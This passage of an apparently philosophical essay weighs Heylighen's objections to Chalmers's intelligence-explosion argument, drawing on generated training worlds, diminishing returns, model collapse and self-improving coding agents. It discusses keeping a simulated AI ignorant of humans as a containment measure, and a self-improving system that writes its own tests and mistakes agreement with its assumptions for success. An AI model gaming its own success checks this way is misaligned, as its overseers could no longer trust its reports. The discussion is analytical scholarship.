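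The company tried this with SIMA, an agent that can act in many different virtual worlds. TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training* reports that testers gave SIMA goals to reach by moving around a generated world. Genie 3 had no information about the goals and simulated what happened next from the agent's actions alone. This is a simple case of what Chalmers proposed, with an agent that perceives and acts in surroundings that respond to it. But a session could last only a few minutes, which TechRepublic considered too short to be of much use to agents or people.

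The next version, *Genie 4*, came out in October 2026. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced more advanced physics, natural human motion and sound. Sessions have not become longer; according to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* product page, the model supports about a minute of continuous interaction. The company says that details can drift and objects may change, especially in longer sessions, and that accurately modelling interactions among several independent agents remains a research challenge.

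These limits matter for Chalmers's reply because he imagined an AI surrounded by other intelligent systems, and a culture needs both other members and time. An agent can carry what it learns from one short session to the next, so one-minute sessions may be enough to practise opening doors, but they are not enough for a friendship or an apprenticeship. Older kinds of simulation, such as video games, can run indefinitely and hold many agents, but people have to build their worlds in advance.

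Generated worlds also don't yet provide much evidence about robots. In one Google DeepMind experiment, the language model Gemini 4 Argon writes a detailed plan for a task, and Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while it generates the scene. The task is carried out only on screen, so the experiment doesn't show whether a physical robot could do it. A robot that practised among drifting objects might also learn the wrong behaviour. The company still lists helping agents like SIMA learn new skills among Genie 4's future uses.

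Brain emulation is further behind. No one has emulated a human brain, with or without a simulated body, so the extra century that Chalmers allowed for embodiment is still a guess.

### A rich culture and an ignorant AI

Chalmers's offer to simulate a culture also conflicts with his advice to keep an AI ignorant of humans while it is in a virtual world, which he summed up as "Minimize input". He wanted designers to remove quirks that might show the AI that someone had made its world. A simulated culture modelled on ours would contain our languages and institutions, and an AI that grew up in it would learn how people think and what persuades them.

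The conflict affects only AI that is not based on humans, which is the kind Chalmers meant the advice for. An emulated person already knows what people are like, and Chalmers preferred to start with emulations, if possible, because they would probably share our basic values. Genie 4 shows how the conflict could arise in practice. Google DeepMind says that the model bases its simulations on how the real world looks and behaves, and that the characters can talk with the user. Giving an AI more to learn from in such a world would also reveal more about us.

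Developers could avoid this by giving a group of AIs a simple world and letting them invent their own culture. The AIs would remain ignorant of humans, but they would have to start without anything people have worked out, and nobody knows how long they would take to get as far as we have.

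## Whether self-improvement stalls without outside input

Heylighen's second argument is against the amplification premise, the step from AI+ to AI++. He argues that a system that improves itself without outside input will make large gains at first, then smaller ones, and finally stop changing. A body matters to this argument only as one possible source of outside input.

### The attractor argument

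An attractor is a region of a system's possible states that the system can enter but not leave. Heylighen's simplest example is taking square roots repeatedly. Starting from 100, this gives 10, 3.16, 1.78 and so on, getting ever closer to 1. Each result becomes the next input, and there is no other input.

Another example is a supercompiler, a program that rewrites other programs to make them run faster. If someone runs it on its own code, the first pass might double its speed, the next might make it 1.3 times faster and the one after that 1.1 times. The total gain would be 2 × 1.3 × 1.1, or 2.86 times, and further passes would add little. Heylighen also pointed to artificial life, simulations in which digital organisms copy themselves with random changes and compete. These simulations produce new forms for a while and then stagnate.

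Heylighen conceded that the early gains might be enough to reach AI+ or AI++. This is a large concession, because Chalmers concludes only that AI++ will exist, not that growth will continue forever. Chalmers imagines machines that double in speed and become 10% more intelligent with every two years of their own working time. In theory they would pass through infinitely many generations in four calendar years, but he says the laws of physics would stop them. Both men therefore expect growth to end, but they disagree about how far it would go before then.

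Part of Heylighen's argument is provable. A closed computer with a finite memory has a finite number of possible states, so it must eventually return to an earlier one. If nothing in it is random, it will then repeat the same cycle forever. But even 1,000 bits of memory, enough for a 125-character text message, allow about 10³⁰¹ states, so the proof gives no useful limit on how long the machine can run before it repeats itself or on how capable it can become.

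The examples do not establish that limit either. Repeatedly taking square roots approaches 1 because of how square roots work, whereas repeated doubling also takes no outside input and grows without end. The supercompiler gains speed, which Chalmers does not count as intelligence, and a faster program that follows the same rules finds the same improvements sooner. Artificial life is better evidence, because people have run the simulations. Researchers in that field hoped to reproduce the unbounded novelty of biological evolution, as *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) recounts. The digital organisms stagnated, but they had no foresight and lived in very simple worlds, so this is weak evidence about machines that can plan their own improvements.

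### How high the ceiling is

Whether shrinking gains prevent superintelligence depends on how quickly they shrink. In the table, each generation of machines improves on the one before by the percentage given.

| Gain in each generation | Result |
|---|---|
| 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, halving each time | Levels off at about 1.21 times the starting level |
| 10%, 9.9%, 9.8% and so on, each gain 99% of the last | Levels off at about 17,000 times |
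| 100%, 50%, 33% and so on, a gain of 1/n in generation n | Reaches 100 times after 99 generations and has no ceiling |
| 10% every time | Reaches 100 times after 49 generations and has no ceiling |

Self-improvement has a ceiling exactly when the gains from all generations have a finite sum. The halving gains add up to 20%, so there is a ceiling. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, and so on also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so there is no ceiling. These gains multiply the starting level by 2, then 3/2, then 4/3, and so on. After 99 generations the last factor is 100/99, and the product of all the factors is 100 because the other terms cancel.

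Shrinking gains in intelligence don't imply a ceiling, and any ceiling could be far above the human level. To rule out AI++, Heylighen would have to show how quickly the gains shrink, but his examples don't measure this.

Shrinking gains can still make an explosion much slower. Suppose the first generation improves on its predecessor by 1/10, the next by 1/11, the next by 1/12 and so on. Reaching 100 times the starting level would take 990 generations, and to do that within 30 years, each generation could last only about 11 days on average. Chalmers's "soon after" could therefore be wrong even if intelligence has no ceiling.

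This sequence also violates a premise of his formal argument, that every machine exceeds its creator by at least a fixed amount, δ. If δ is 10%, the second generation already falls short. Yet the machines still eventually reach 100 times the starting level, so the premise is stronger than his conclusion requires.

### Values as a limiting resource

Heylighen also thought that a closed AI would lack values and so could not tell what matters. A program can change its own code in many ways, but without some standard it cannot tell which changes are improvements. A lack of values could therefore slow an intelligence explosion, much as a lack of energy could.

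Chalmers called this point intriguing, but replied that "the only reason he gives" is that values require a rich environment, and that an AI with such an environment need not face this problem. This is a reasonable answer on values, but Heylighen gives other reasons for expecting growth to level off. His points about square roots, the supercompiler and the stagnation of artificial life do not depend on values, and Chalmers's reply to him mentions none of them.

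A rich environment may not be enough to supply values, either. A robot in a busy kitchen gets plenty of feedback, but it can't learn that breaking plates is bad just by seeing a broken one, though its designers can tell it so. Chalmers suggests elsewhere that people who value scientific progress could build systems that value it too, and that those systems would naturally pass the value on to their successors. If so, designers can supply values at the start, and each machine does not have to acquire them from its own surroundings.

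### Chalmers on diminishing returns

Chalmers answers the rest of Heylighen's argument in his remarks on diminishing returns, which are partly a reply to another critic, the computer scientist Drew McDermott. McDermott objected that a series of exponentially shrinking increases will reach a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude such a series, because every increase must be at least δ. That is correct, but a definition cannot guarantee that anyone will be able to build the next machine. Chalmers accepted that this depends on the proportionality thesis, which links gains in intelligence to gains in design ability.

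McDermott also argued that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers did not think his argument depended on extending any single method that far, because he expected more intelligent systems to keep finding new and better ones. This is a good reply to the square root and supercompiler examples, since each applies one fixed procedure repeatedly.

In the 2010 article, Chalmers had called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion. But he suspected that a 10% increase in intelligence would lead to breakthroughs that made the next increase larger than 10%. He also considered whether a search by small improvements might get stuck at a local peak, where every small change makes the design worse. He thought this less likely because designs can vary in an enormous number of ways, which leaves many routes to improvement. Designers can also spot a promising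 design some distance away and go straight to it, which he calls "hill-leaping". Even if intelligence did level off, a small gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would still have some of the effects of an explosion.

None of this measures how the gains would change from one generation to the next. Chalmers reports that at a discussion in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience said the same reasoning seems to predict a "teaching explosion", in which a superteacher trains even better teachers, and so on. Chalmers doubted that this would happen. A teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the capacity of the human brain may impose a limit. AI designers can change the machine's equivalent of the brain, which teachers cannot do to their pupils. But the example should still worry Chalmers, because it shows that people can use a skill to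 teach that same skill without improving it much.

### A model that learns only from itself

The clearest modern case of a closed system is a language model that trains its successor only on its own output. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) worked out what happens to such a system in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible text. Call the old model's probabilities Q and its successor's R. If the successor learns to predict text that the old model generates, its average error is

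H(Q) + D(Q‖R).

H(Q) is the unpredictability of the old model's output, which the successor cannot change. D(Q‖R) measures how far the successor's probabilities differ from the old ones, and is zero only when the two are the same. The successor therefore does best by copying the old model exactly, so perfect training brings no improvement.

In practice the successor learns from only a finite sample, so the copy is imperfect. Zenil and colleagues analyse a simple case where each generation draws N samples from the last and adopts their frequencies as its own probabilities. They measure diversity by the chance that two random outputs differ. On average, each generation loses 1/N of the remaining diversity. With 100 samples per generation, about 37% is left after 100 generations, and eventually every output is the same, which is an attractor of the kind Heylighen had in mind. *Self-Improvement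 of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar loss, known as model collapse, that can occur when real models train repeatedly on earlier models' output.

It may take little outside input to prevent this. In another simple case, Zenil and colleagues mix a share of outside data into each generation and ignore sampling errors. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1% of the original error is left after 99 generations, and it keeps shrinking. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size. The error shrinks towards zero exactly when the sum of the shares grows without limit, so the outside share can itself fall towards zero as long as it does not fall too fast.

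According to the paper's subtitle, the singularity is not near without "symbolic model synthesis". This requirement is less restrictive than it sounds, because the phrase covers any building and testing of explicit structures, such as programs, equations and causal models, and a neural network can do this. Zenil and colleagues think that Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra already incorporate such synthesis. They also argue that a chess program that learns by playing against itself is not closed, because the rules of chess decide who won. A computer that runs a program, or a checker that rejects an invalid proof, supplies outside feedback in the same way.

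The difficult case is a system that has to improve its own tests. The rules of chess stay fixed, but a machine investigating an unfamiliar physical process may have to decide what to measure and which experiments would distinguish between rival theories. If it also writes its own tests of success, it may mistake agreement with its own assumptions for success. This is a better version of Heylighen's worry about values, and Chalmers's answer does not fully address it, because a machine can have a rich environment and still choose poor tests.

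### Experiments in self-improvement

Some AI systems need very little human data for further training. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a language model generates its own programming puzzles and learns by solving them. The task in each puzzle is to find a program's output, an input that would produce a given output, or a program that fits a set of examples. A computer runs the code to check that the puzzles work and the answers are right. The trained models did better at coding and mathematics than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of human-curated examples.

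The "zero" refers only to this stage of training. The system starts from a language model that has already learned from human text, and running the code provides a check that does not depend on the model's judgment. The system is therefore not closed, but it shows that people need not supply the exercises.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, another system from 2025, changes its own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help. Chalmers noted in 2012 that work on implementing such machines lagged far behind the theory. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces proof with testing. A coding agent, a program built around a language model, edits its own code, and the system tests each new version on programming tasks. It keeps the working versions in an archive and picks from them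 to make the next ones, so it can return to an older design if the latest one leads to no further improvement. The agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, rose from 20% to 50%.

The language model inside the agent stayed the same, as did the procedure for maintaining the archive and choosing which agents to modify. The gains came from better tools and working methods, and the benchmark provided the outside test.

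Later systems change more of the process. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes Hyperagents, a system that can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. This comes close to measuring the ability Chalmers's argument depends on, which is producing better successors, since the agent that programs best may not produce the best successors.

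*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) is more pessimistic and concludes that "current self-improvement consistently saturates". For example, when a model revises its own answers, the improvement usually stops after a few rounds. But the studies the paper cites for this are from 2023 and 2024, and a model that rereads its own answer without getting new information is close to a closed system. Its failure to keep improving is weak evidence about systems that can run code or perform experiments.

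### Progress at the AI companies

AI companies are open systems that constantly take in people, new chips and new data. Their records can still show whether gains are shrinking as AI does more of the work.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on how well the company's models predict a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, which evaluates AI systems. The measure is log-perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts better. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

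This is the opposite of what we would expect from diminishing returns, but AI may not be the main cause of the jump. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) suggests, without claiming to know, that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up this kind of training, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. If that is what happened, the jump may be a delayed gain that won't be repeated.

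Evidence from 2019 to 2025 suggests that outside input mattered a great deal. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using different combinations of public model designs and data sets from those years. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer designs 3.7 times. This fits Heylighen's view that a system needs more than its own cleverness. But some of the gain from data came from better ways of selecting and cleaning text, and a machine could get better at that too.

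In an interview published on 29 November 2026, Google DeepMind head Koray Kavukcuoglu described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In that report, the term refers to AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, so people are still part of the process.

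### The Global Brain

A laboratory in which people and AI improve the next system together resembles the way Heylighen expected superintelligence to come about. He thought it would emerge from the Global Brain, a network of people and technology. He expected this network to outpace any stand-alone AI because its human members have bodies and values and constantly bring in new information and problems, all of which a closed system lacks. The network also benefits from progress in AI, since people can connect a better program to it as soon as someone writes one.

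The AI researcher François Chollet argued similarly in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* that most of our intelligence lies in our civilisation, and that science advances at a roughly steady pace despite exponentially growing effort. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading proponent of the intelligence explosion, replied that brains matter too, since people can do things that chimpanzees cannot. Science is also an imperfect comparison for self-improving AI, because scientists do not redesign their own brains.

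Chalmers listed Heylighen among the wholehearted sceptics, but Heylighen's Global Brain could qualify as AI+, since Chalmers allows AI+ to include minds extended by technology. He adds that such a mind might find further ways to enhance itself and so start an intelligence explosion.

Chalmers had in mind people with brain implants or other technological extensions rather than a network of billions of people, and it is debatable whether such a network is a single mind. If it is, the standard for AI+ may be too easy to meet. Large organisations equipped with computers already do things that no individual could, such as designing an airliner, so by that standard the world might have had AI+ for decades.

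The disagreement is greater over AI++. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson suggested that rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually produce superintelligence anyway. Chalmers replied that this would take too long. IQ scores rise by about three points a decade, or 90 points in 300 years, and he thought this would produce AI+ at best. He considered economic and cultural development more powerful, but saw little reason to expect it to produce AI++ within centuries.

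He could say the same about the Global Brain if its growth depended mainly on people. But its computers can improve much faster than people, so the slow growth of human culture is a poor guide to how fast the whole network could develop. The faster the machines improve, the more likely their human partners are to hold them back, as Chalmers expected of any system with a biological core. Heylighen's case for the network then depends on people continuing to contribute something that the machines cannot get more quickly from sensors, experiments and one another.
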